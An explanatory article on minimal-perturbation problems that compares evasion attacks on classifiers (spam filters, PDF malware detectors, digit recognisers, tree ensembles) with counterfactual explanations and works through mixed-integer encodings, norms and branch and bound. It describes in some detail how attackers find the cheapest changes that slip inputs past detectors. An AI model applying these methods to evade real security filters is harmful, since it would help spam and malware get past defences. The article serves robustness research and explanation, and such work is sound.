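# Minimal perturbations by mixed-integer optimisation: how evasion attacks and counterfactual explanations relate and differ

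## What are evasion attacks, counterfactual explanations and mixed-integer optimisation?

An evasion attack changes an input to an already trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might misspell a few words to get an email past a filter. A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise, as when a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her salary were £15,000 higher. Both involve looking for a small change to an input that changes the model's decision, so both can be written as the minimal-perturbation problem, which is to find, among the allowed inputs that the model assigns to a different (or a chosen) class, the one closest to the original input. Mixed-integer optimisation (MIO) covers optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.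 For several common kinds of model, it can solve the minimal-perturbation problem and prove that no smaller change would work.

### Classifiers, scores and decision boundaries

A classifier assigns an input, a list of numbers called features, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers compute a score from the features and compare it with a threshold. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary.

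An invented loan model has three features. Its score is the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, minus 10 for each open loan, plus 7.5 for each pet, minus 25, and it approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000, two open loans and no pets scores 30 − 20 + 0 − 25 = −15, so the model rejects her. She would reach zero with an income of £45,000, with £5,000 more income and one loan fewer, or with two pets. A model fitted to past data can pick up a weight on pets by accident, even though no bank would choose to reward them. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses a similar applicant to compare counterfactual explanations with attacks. Advice to earn £5,000 more and pay off a loan is a counterfactual explanation, while claiming two pets she does not own on the application form is an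 attack.

His other example is a model that recognises handwritten digits. Its input is a grey-scale image of 28 × 28 pixels, giving 784 features, and its classes are the digits 0 to 9. Such a model typically computes a score for each digit and returns the digit with the highest score, so its decision boundaries lie where the two highest scores are equal. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, unlike a line of a loan form, which the applicant understands. Research on attacks has mostly used images, as Freiesleben notes, while research on counterfactual explanations has mostly used tables of meaningful features.

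### Where evasion attacks come from

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the study of such attacks to work on spam filters in 2004. Many papers date it from 2014, when neural networks for images became its main subject, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. They also distinguish evasion, where the attacker alters only the inputs to a trained model, from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

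*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game. Each change to an email costs the spammer something, because a mangled message sells less, while getting past the filter brings a fixed gain. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the email past the filter, and sends the altered email only if the cost is below the gain. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely.

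Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought that assumption unrealistic. Their attacker can only submit emails and see whether the filter blocks them. They measured cost as a weighted sum of the changes to the spammer's ideal email, so deleting the product's name can add more to the cost than deleting another word. For filters that add up weighted features, they proved that the attacker can get as close as they like to the minimum cost with a manageable number of queries when features vary continuously. When features are either present or absent and every change has the same weight, their method finds an email whose cost is at most twice the minimum.

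Attacks on more complicated classifiers followed. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) found it easy to evade support vector machines and neural networks that detect malicious PDF files. They fixed a maximum distance from the original file and, within it, pushed the score as far as possible towards "legitimate". They did not look for the smallest change, because an input that only just crosses the boundary stops working as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little.

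In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a chosen label. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images, and for every image they tried, they found one that a person could hardly tell from the original. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

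### Where counterfactual explanations come from

Counterfactual explanations come from a philosophical debate about sentences of the form "if S were the case, Q would be the case". David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, whose account Freiesleben traces, held that such a sentence is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Whether the sentence is true therefore depends on what "closest" means, which Lewis himself admitted was the weak spot of his theory.

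Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. Here a possible world is an input to a model, and the closest world is the nearest input that gives a different result. Such an explanation describes only how the decision depended on facts about the person, and leaves out the model's inner workings, which may involve millions of variables. Wachter and colleagues were writing about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as containing no legally binding right to an explanation. Companies can offer counterfactuals even without such a right, and without disclosing algorithms they have reasons to keep secret.

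Wachter and colleagues gave such explanations three purposes: to help a person understand a decision, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what she could change to get a better result next time. A single counterfactual may not serve all three. If it names a fact that is correct and beyond her control, she learns something about the decision but can neither dispute the fact nor act on it. This is one reason they recommend giving several. Computer scientists took up the proposal quickly, and three years later Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) reviewed 39 papers with algorithms for generating counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*. Many of the techniques came from research on attacks, and researchers have disputed ever since whether an adversarial example is simply a counterfactual under another name.

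### Four ways to measure a change

Finding the closest changed input requires a measure of distance, calculated from the differences in each feature between the original input, x, and the changed one, x′. Attack research commonly uses L0, L2 and L∞, which *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) defines for images. Wachter and colleagues suggest L1 as a first choice for explanations. The table gives all four distances for two changes to an input with three features.

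| Measure | What it computes | Change (3, −4, 0) | Change (0, 0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 | 6 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares (ordinary straight-line distance) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 6 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 4 | 6 |

The second change is smaller under L0 and L1, while the first is smaller under L2 and L∞. Whether a change is minimal therefore depends on the measure used. Units matter too. If income is in pounds and loans are a count, an extra £1 adds as much to the size of the change as an extra loan. To correct for this, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data.

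### Mixed-integer optimisation

An optimisation problem consists of variables to choose, an objective to maximise or minimise, and constraints that the choice must satisfy. If the objective and constraints are all linear, meaning they use only weighted sums of the variables, solvers work well even on large problems. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines mixed-integer optimisation (MIO) as allowing both continuous variables and variables restricted to whole numbers. The whole numbers are often 0 and 1, so that a variable can represent a yes-or-no choice.

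Data about people contain many such choices. Wachter and colleagues used a model of law students' grades in which race was coded 0 or 1, and their search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, which match neither category. They worked around this by fixing race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, then keeping the closer result. This works for one feature, but thirty yes-or-no features would require more than a billion runs.

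The spammer's problem shows how 0-1 variables express a search for the cheapest change. Let δᵢ be 1 if the spammer alters word i and 0 if not. Let cᵢ be the cost of the alteration, gᵢ the amount by which it lowers the spam score, and G the amount by which the email exceeds the filter's threshold. The spammer wants to

minimise Σ cᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢδᵢ ≥ G, with every δᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

Dalvi and colleagues wrote the problem in essentially this form in 2004, with a separate variable for each possible replacement of a feature. They also pointed out that it is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large instance quickly.

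Solvers commonly use branch and bound to solve such problems. *Integer Programming* (Wu, 2026) uses a two-variable teaching example that is small enough to follow by hand, and SMU's *Branch-and-Bound Example 2* solves it line by line. The goal is to find non-negative integers a and b that maximise 5a + 8b, subject to a + b ≤ 6 and 5a + 9b ≤ 45.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement. The resulting problem, called the relaxation, is easy to solve, and its best solution is a = 2.25 and b = 3.75, with a value of 41.25. Every whole-number solution is also allowed in the relaxation, so none can have a value above 41.25. Rounding the relaxation's solution does not give the best whole-number solution. The nearest whole-number point, a = 2 and b = 4, breaks the second constraint (10 + 36 = 46), and rounding down to a = 2 and b = 3 yields only 34.

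Since a must be a whole number, it is either at most 2 or at least 3. The solver splits the problem into these two branches, solves the relaxation of each, and splits again where fractions remain. It can stop exploring a branch when no point in it satisfies the constraints, when the relaxed solution is whole, or when the branch's bound is no better than a solution already found.

| Branch | Best relaxed point (a, b) | Value | Consequence |
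|---|---|---|---|
| whole problem | (2.25, 3.75) | 41.25 | split on a |
| a ≥ 3 | (3, 3) | 39 | whole numbers: first solution |
| a ≤ 2 | (2, 3.89) | 41.11 | split on b |
| a ≤ 2, b ≤ 3 | (2, 3) | 34 | close: worse than 39 |
| a ≤ 2, b ≥ 4 | (1.8, 4) | 41 | split on a |
| a = 2, b ≥ 4 | none | – | close: constraints conflict |
| a ≤ 1, b ≥ 4 | (1, 4.44) | 40.56 | split on b |
| a ≤ 1, b = 4 | (1, 4) | 37 | close: worse than 39 |
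| a ≤ 1, b ≥ 5 | (0, 5) | 40 | whole numbers: new best |

After the first split, the solver has a solution with value 39 and an upper bound of 41, because 41.11 rounds down when every possible value is a whole number. The difference between the two is called the gap. Someone who stopped there would know that the solution's value is at least 95% of the optimum. At the end, no branch is open, the bound has fallen to 40, and the solver has a solution with value 40. This proves that no better solution exists, and such a proof is called an optimality certificate. Wu splits on b first and reaches the same answer.

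When the aim is to minimise a distance, the roles reverse. Any x′ that changes the decision gives an upper limit on the smallest change, and the relaxation gives a lower one. If a solver runs out of time with an x′ at distance 5 and a lower bound of 4.5, the true minimum is between the two. The time needed to close this gap depends heavily on how closely the relaxation follows the whole-number problem. According to Justin and colleagues, this closeness often predicts a problem's difficulty better than the number of variables or constraints does.

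### Exact search and gradient search

Most attacks and most counterfactual algorithms don't produce certificates. They use the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly. The method takes a small step in the direction that moves the score towards the wanted class, recomputes the gradient, and repeats, while penalising or limiting the distance from x. This is fast, and it works on networks far too large for exact search. But it can end in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Biggio and colleagues warned that their attack might stop at such a point without evading the detector. Wachter and colleagues restart from several random points and keep the best result, which makes a good solution more likely but doesn't guarantee that it is the best possible.

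In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how close a gradient attack comes to the minimum perturbation. They took ten images of digits and tried to make a network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, first with a strong gradient attack and then with Reluplex, an exact verification algorithm for neural networks. Reluplex is not an MIO solver, but like one it either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. By narrowing the distance step by step, they located the minimum to within 0.001. Under L∞, the gradient attack came on average within 11.6% of the proven minimum. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because the gradient had at first led away from it. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much.

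The network had fewer than 100 hidden units, which was small even for 2017, and the exact search finished only 38 of the 90 tasks under L∞ (81 of 90 on a second network, trained to resist attacks). The averages include only the finished tasks. The experiment therefore supports using a good gradient attack for a rough estimate, but not relying on it when a claim about a particular input depends on having found the smallest change.

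Exact search also requires more knowledge of the model. Verma and colleagues group counterfactual algorithms by the access they need: solver-based methods need the model's complete internals, gradient methods need its gradients and therefore a differentiable score, and a third group needs only its predictions. An MIO solver needs every weight of a network or every split of a decision tree written as constraints. A bank can provide this for its own loan model, but a spammer usually cannot do so for someone else's filter. The spammer can instead query the filter in the way Lowd and Meek studied, or attack a home-made copy and hope that the result also works on the original.

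## In what sense are the two the same optimisation problem?

Let f be a trained model, x the original input, t the class someone wants the model to return, d a distance, and A the set of allowed inputs. The minimal-perturbation problem is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t and x′ ∈ A.

Several researchers have noticed that this formula covers both attacks and explanations. Wachter and colleagues called the smallest class-changing alteration of an image "a counterfactual by a different name", given the right distance. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, describe the two problems as formally the same but different in motive. The change should be small in an explanation because changing features is costly, and in an attack because a small change is hard to detect. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also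 write one formula for both. These comparisons leave d and A open, and different choices of d and A can give answers that have almost nothing in common.

### The published formulas side by side

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) defines the "optimal evasion problem". The tutorial by Justin and colleagues gives one formula for counterfactual explanations and, in a separate part, another for verifying that a model withstands attacks. The table uses the original symbols.

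| | Evasion | Attack verification | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | x | x | x̄ |
| Changed input | x′ | x + u | x |
| Quantity to minimise | d(x, x′) | ‖u‖ | c(x, x̄) |
| Condition on the class | c(x′) ≠ c(x) | f(x + u) = k, where k ≠ y | f(x) = y |
| Allowed inputs | whole input space | any u | any x, plus requirements of the application |

Some letters have different meanings in different columns. The letter c is the classifier in the evasion column and the cost of a change in the counterfactual column. The letter y is the current class in the verification column and the desired class in the counterfactual column.

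Writing x′ for x + u turns ‖u‖ into ‖x′ − x‖, a distance between the two inputs. The cost c(x, x̄) is more general, since it could be higher for raising an income than for lowering it. But different changes also have different costs for attackers, and Kantchelian and colleagues intend d to represent those costs.

The conditions on the class differ only in whether the changed input must fall in a particular class or may fall in any class other than the original. With two classes, these conditions are the same. With ten digits, one can find the smallest change to any other class by solving the problem for each of the nine other digits and keeping the smallest result. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an attack without a chosen target as a faster and often less accurate way of doing this.

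One version of the attack problem differs in substance from the counterfactual problem. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) require the new class to differ from the true label rather than from the model's current prediction. If the model already misclassifies an image, the smallest attack is therefore no change at all, while a counterfactual explanation still needs a nonzero change. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right on 80% of inputs, the other 20% need zero change. On inputs that the model classifies correctly, the two requirements are equivalent.

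The two problems can also differ in the allowed set A. For images, attack research usually lets A contain every image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) defines counterfactuals over a feasible domain, which can exclude changes that a person cannot make. Shrinking A cannot reduce the size of the smallest successful change, because every input in the smaller set was also in the larger one. So a proof that no change below a certain size works for an attacker who can alter every feature also holds for an applicant who can alter only some of them, provided the distance is the same.

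Both evasion attacks and counterfactual explanations can involve variables restricted to whole numbers. Pixel intensities, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignored this restriction during their search and rounded afterwards. When rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

### A linear classifier, worked through

For a model with two classes, the condition on the class is that the score reach a threshold, which is how Kurtz (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations and Mathematical Optimization*, writes it for loan decisions. Take an invented linear classifier with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and an input that scores −1.2. The class flips at 0, and for now every input is allowed. A change δ = x′ − x must then satisfy

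0.6δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ + 0.2δ₃ + 0.1δ₄ ≥ 1.2.

Under L1, a unit of change adds the same distance whichever feature it is made to, so all of the change should go to the feature that raises the score most per unit. That is feature 1, which must rise by 1.2 / 0.6 = 2.0. Under L∞, only the largest single change counts. Once one feature has moved, the others can move just as far without adding distance, so all four rise by 1.0 and together add the required 1.2 to the score. Under L2, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. The table gives the size of each of these changes under all four distances.

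| Distance minimised | Smallest change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| L2 | (1.44, 0.72, 0.48, 0.24) | 4 | 2.88 | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| L∞ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Under L0, the minimum is a change to one feature. The four features are equally good choices, whether the rise needed is 2, 4, 6 or 12, because L0 ignores the size of the change.

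The model, the input and the target class are the same in every row, so the distance alone determines whether the answer is a single large change or a small shift in every feature. Browne and Swift remark that switching metrics does not fundamentally change the method, but a person can act on "raise feature 1 by 2" much more easily than on four simultaneous adjustments. The choice matters less when all features are binary. Kantchelian and colleagues note that L1 and L2 then reduce to counting changed features, and that L∞ equals 1 for every possible change.

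### The general rule

The same reasoning works for any norm and any linear classifier. Let w be the vector of weights and s the shortfall, the amount by which the score must rise. Define the dual norm ‖w‖* as the largest rise in score that a change of size 1 can produce, that is, the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Doubling a change doubles its effect on the score, so a change of size r can raise the score by at most r‖w‖*. To make up the shortfall, r‖w‖* must be at least s, and a change in the best direction achieves this with nothing to spare. The smallest change therefore has size

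s / ‖w‖*.

- For L1, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, so the minimum is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2.0.
- For L2, it is the ordinary length of the weight vector, so the minimum is 1.2 / √0.5 ≈ 1.70.
- For L∞, it is the sum of the absolute weights, so the minimum is 1.2 / 1.2 = 1.0.

L0 falls outside the rule because it is not a norm: doubling a change leaves the number of changed features as it was.

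With many features, the L∞ minimum can become very small. Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, and the shortfall is again 1.2. Raising every pixel by about 0.15 is enough. Changing as few pixels as possible would mean raising at least 120 of them, each across the whole range from 0 to 1.

Rescaling the features can also alter which feature the smallest change uses. Dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues do, is equivalent in the rule to multiplying the feature's weight by that deviation. If feature 2 typically varies three times as much as the others, its effective weight becomes 0.9. The smallest change under the rescaled L1 then raises feature 2 by 4.0 and leaves feature 1 unchanged.

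Their experiment on law students' grades shows a similar effect in a small neural network. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48.0, they looked for the nearest input with an average predicted grade. With L2 and no rescaling, the answer was an impossible grade-point average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so in raw units even a large change to the grade average added little to the distance. After rescaling by the standard deviation, L2 gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. The rescaled L1 left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered only the exam score, to 32.4.

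Carlini and Wagner describe two well-known attacks that treat a neural network as linear close to x, although it is not linear. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, which is the L∞ answer. DeepFool computes the L2 answer, takes a step towards it, and repeats from the new point until the class changes.

### Limits on features, and counting them

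Now suppose feature 1 can rise by at most 1.5, so that it supplies at most 0.9 of the required 1.2. The L2 and L∞ answers stay the same, since they raise feature 1 by only 1.44 and 1.0. The L1 answer becomes raising feature 1 by 1.5 and feature 2 by 1.0, for a total change of 2.5. The L0 answer now differs from the L1 answer, because raising feature 2 alone by 4.0 gives a larger total change but alters only one feature.

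If the limit of 1.5 applies to all four features, no single feature is enough. Finding the smallest set that is enough means choosing which features to change, and this takes a 0-1 variable zᵢ for each one:

minimise z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄

subject to 0.6δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ + 0.2δ₃ + 0.1δ₄ ≥ 1.2, with 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1.5zᵢ and every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

When zᵢ is 0, feature i cannot change, and when zᵢ is 1, it can rise by up to 1.5. The inequality δᵢ ≤ 1.5zᵢ is a big-M constraint, which is a linear constraint that a 0-1 variable switches on or off using a large constant. Here the constant can be as small as 1.5 because the features have limits.

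In the relaxation, where the zᵢ may be fractions, the optimal choice is zᵢ = δᵢ / 1.5. The objective is then the L1 distance divided by 1.5, with a minimum of 2.5 / 1.5 ≈ 1.67. The number of changed features must be whole, so at least two have to change. Features 1 and 2 can supply 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, which is enough, so the relaxation's bound certifies that two is optimal and the solver doesn't need to branch.

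Looser limits would make the bound much weaker. If each feature could rise by 100, the relaxation's minimum would be 2 / 100 = 0.02, which shows only that at least one feature has to change. Tjeng and colleagues point out that L1, L2 and L∞ can all go into the objective without extra integer variables.

With four features and equal costs, one could solve this without a solver by sorting the features by how much each can contribute and taking them in order. But Kantchelian and colleagues also allow a different cost for each changed feature, and unequal costs turn this into the spammer's problem of choosing the lowest-cost set of words to alter.

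The example also has a tie, because features 1 and 3 can supply exactly 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. A solver will normally return only one of the two optimal pairs. The two uses can therefore share an optimisation problem, but an attacker needs only one of its solutions, while an explanation based on the closest possible world should arguably include both. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, hold that the closest-world reading requires reasoning over all the class-changing inputs at the minimum distance, and they express the explanation as a list of alternatives joined by "or".

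### Constraint, penalty and budget

So far the wanted class has been a hard constraint. A mixed-integer solver can handle this directly, once someone has expressed the model in linear constraints. Gradient methods cannot, because the class jumps from one value to another and gives them no slope to follow. They move the class into the objective instead:

minimise d(x, x′) + c · ℓ(x′), with x′ ∈ A.

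The loss ℓ measures how far the model is from returning the wanted class, and the constant c weights this loss relative to the distance. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) presents a weighted sum of this kind as the typical way to generate counterfactuals, and Carlini and Wagner use one for their attacks. Some researchers multiply the distance by the constant instead, which makes no difference because only the ratio between the two weights matters.

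Carlini and Wagner state that for some value of c, this problem has the same optimal solution as the constrained one. Whether it does depends on the loss. Suppose that ℓ is zero wherever the model returns the wanted class, and that elsewhere it is at least m times the distance to the nearest allowed input of that class. Any x′ then lies within ℓ(x′)/m of an allowed input of the wanted class, which is itself at least the true minimum distance d* from x. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) is at least d* − ℓ(x′)/m, so the objective d(x, x′) + cℓ(x′) is at least d* + (c − 1/m)ℓ(x′). If c is greater than 1/m, no x′ can bring the objective below d*.

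In the linear example without limits, where the loss is the remaining shortfall, m is 0.6 under L1. Any c above 1.67 gives the exact answer, a rise of 2.0 in feature 1, while any c below 1.67 makes it optimal to change nothing.

Wachter and colleagues use a different loss, the squared gap between the score and the target score, weighted by λ. A squared gap is almost flat near the boundary, so no suitable m exists and the optimum always stops slightly short of the boundary. With λ = 10, feature 1 rises by 1.86 and the score reaches −0.08; with λ = 100, the values are 1.99 and −0.008. They therefore raise λ step by step until the result is close enough.

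Gradient descent works badly if the constant c is very large from the start. On a digit classifier, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger than necessary because the first steps went straight towards the wanted class without keeping the distance small. They therefore search for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each. The resulting change was at most 5% larger than the best result from any value of c in 70% of cases, and at most 30% larger in 98% of cases. These figures don't measure the distance to a proven minimum.

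The third form fixes a budget ε and looks for an allowed input of the wanted class within distance ε of x. Many attacks use a variant that pushes the loss as far as possible within the budget. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) treats these as a separate family from attacks that minimise the perturbation. Attacks that use this variant generally change the input more than is needed to change the class. With an L1 budget of 2.5, the strongest attack on the linear example raises feature 1 by 2.5 and takes the score to +0.3, although a rise of 2.0 would have changed the class.

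A series of budget problems can still recover the minimum. If a budget is large enough, so is every larger one, and if it is too small, so is every smaller one. Suppose we know a solution to the linear example at an L1 distance of 5. A budget of ε can raise the score by at most 0.6ε, so 2.5 is enough (a rise of 1.5), but 1.25 (0.75) and 1.875 (1.125) are too small. The minimum is therefore between 1.875 and 2.5. Each test halves the interval, and 13 tests locate the minimum to within 0.001.

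This approach works in both fields. Tjeng and colleagues note that a solver for bounded perturbations can find minimum distortions by such a search. Vidal and Ferry describe MACE, an explanation method that does the same with a satisfiability solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once.

Whenever the search concludes that a distance ε is too small, that conclusion must be proved. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) observes that most methods for computing counterfactuals are heuristics. A heuristic that finds nothing within ε may have missed a solution. An exact solver that reports infeasibility has ruled out every allowed input within ε, so the model is robust around x up to that distance. If the solver considered only one target class, as in the formula of Justin and colleagues,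 the certificate covers only that class, and a full certificate requires the same result for all the other target classes.

Tjeng and colleagues applied this method to every test image for one digit classifier, with an L∞ budget of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved that the rest had none within that budget.

A certified minimum gives the recipient of an explanation the same guarantee: if the nearest counterfactual is at distance r, every allowed input closer than r gets the original decision. The explanation may reveal little else about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could still be the true one. They proved that counterfactual explanations are not informative if we know only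 that the score is a differentiable function of the input. Such explanations become informative if we know a limit on how fast the score can change.

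## How does a solver find the smallest change for a tree ensemble?

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether an income is below £30,000. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and compares the total with a threshold. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data, while boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In both, the total changes only when a feature crosses one of the tested values. The gradient is zero everywhere else, so it can't guide a search.

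Kantchelian and colleagues showed how to write the trees as linear constraints for a mixed-integer solver. Their example is a single tree with two features, x₀ and x₁. The tree first tests whether x₀ is below 2. If it is, the tree then tests whether x₀ is below 1; if not, it tests whether x₁ is below 1. The original input, (0, 3), ends in leaf 1, which has a score of −2. The aim is to change the input so that the score is at least 0.

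| Leaf | Inputs that end there | Score | Nearest of them to (0, 3) | L0 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ < 1 | −2 | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | 1 | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ < 1 | −1 | (2, just under 1) | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 2 | (2, 3) | 1 | 4 |

With one tree, this table is enough to solve the problem. Only leaves 2 and 4 score high enough. Leaf 2 is closer under L2, so the smallest change raises x₀ from 0 to 1. Under L0 the two leaves tie, because raising x₀ to 1 and raising it to 2 both change one feature.

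The same method fails for an ensemble, because an input ends in one leaf of every tree. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Many are contradictory, such as those where one leaf requires x₀ to be below 1 and another requires it to be above 2, but the number of consistent combinations can still grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

### From tests to constraints

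The encoding has a 0-1 variable for each test. In the example, p₀ is 1 if x₀ < 2, p₁ is 1 if x₀ < 1, and p₂ is 1 if x₁ < 1. Trees that contain the same test share its variable, so the test has the same result in all of them.

An x₀ below 1 is also below 2, so p₁ cannot be 1 while p₀ is 0. One constraint rules this out:

p₁ ≤ p₀.

A feature with K tested values needs K − 1 inequalities of this kind, one for each pair of neighbouring values. They leave K + 1 possible patterns, one for each interval the feature can fall in.

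Each leaf also has a variable, l₁ to l₄, which is 1 if the changed input ends there and 0 if it does not. An input ends in exactly one leaf, so the four variables add up to 1. They must also agree with the tests. An input that passes the first test ends in leaf 1 or 2, and any other input ends in leaf 3 or 4:

l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄).

The constraints for the later tests are weaker, because an input may never reach them:

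l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄.

Suppose p₀ is 1 and p₁ is 0. The first of these constraints then makes l₃ and l₄ zero, and l₁ ≤ p₁ makes l₁ zero, which leaves l₂ = 1. Any other consistent pattern of tests also singles out one leaf. The solver can therefore treat the leaf variables as continuous and branch only on the tests. Kantchelian and colleagues chose this approach to shorten the search. Their encoding also needs no big-M constants.

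The condition on the class is a weighted sum of the leaf variables:

−2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.

With a thousand trees, this sum runs over the leaves of all of them, and the other constraints keep the same form.

The encoding has no variable for the value of x₀, only for the interval it falls in. This is enough to calculate the distance. All values in an interval lead to the same leaves, so the best one is the value closest to the original, and its distance is known before the search starts. For x₀, which starts at 0, the squared distances are 0 for staying below 1, 1 for moving to between 1 and 2, and 4 for moving to 2 or more. The sum 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ gives exactly these three numbers. If both variables are 0, it equals 4; setting p₀ to 1 lowers it to 1, and setting p₁ to 1 as well lowers it to 0. For x₁, which starts at 3, dropping below 1 costs 2² = 4, so the term is 4p₂. The whole problem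 under L2 is therefore to

minimise 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂

subject to the constraints above. Although L2 involves squares, the objective is linear, because the squaring happens before the search. Under L0 the objective becomes 1 − p₁ + p₂. It does not contain p₀, so the solver has no reason to prefer x₀ = 1 to x₀ = 2. L∞ takes one extra continuous variable, b, which must be at least as large as the change in each feature and which the solver minimises.

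There is no smallest change that takes x₁ from 3 to below 1, because every value below 1 has another value between it and 1. For example, 0.999 needs a smaller change than 0.99. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this problem by stepping 0.0001 past the tested value.

Further linear constraints can exclude inputs that make no sense. A model often stores a category, such as marital status, as several 0-1 features of which exactly one is 1. If pᵢ is 1 when feature i is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the constraint for K such features is p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1. It prevents the solver from returning someone who is both married and single, or the fractional race values that Wachter and colleagues got from their gradient search.

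### Solving the example

The relaxation allows the pᵢ to be fractions. Its best solution under L2 has p₀ = 1, p₁ = 1/3 and p₂ = 0, which puts one third of the input in leaf 1 and two thirds in leaf 2. The score is then −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, which is just enough, and the squared distance is 2/3. A real input can't be split between two leaves, but the solution proves that the squared distance must be at least 2/3.

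The solver now branches on p₁. If p₁ is 1, p₀ must also be 1, so the input ends in leaf 1 and the score of −2 breaks the class constraint. If p₁ is 0, the objective is 4 − 3p₀ + 4p₂. Its minimum is 1, reached at leaf 2, where p₀ = 1 and p₂ = 0. No branches remain to search, so the solver has proved that raising x₀ to 1 is the smallest change.

In an ensemble, the relaxation can split the input between leaves in every tree at once, using a different split in each tree to raise the total. The solver may then need many branches to close the gap.

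### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that for some ensembles it is hard to find any input with a positive score, let alone the nearest one. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

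Any such list can be turned into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if it is above 0.5, and each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. The clause "A or not-B or C" is false only when A is false, B is true and C is false, so only one path through its tree corresponds to a false clause. With 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −13, and every other leaf has the value 1. If all the clauses are true, the trees' values add up to 13. If one or more are false, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the clauses can all be true together, so a fast method for finding one on every ensemble would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

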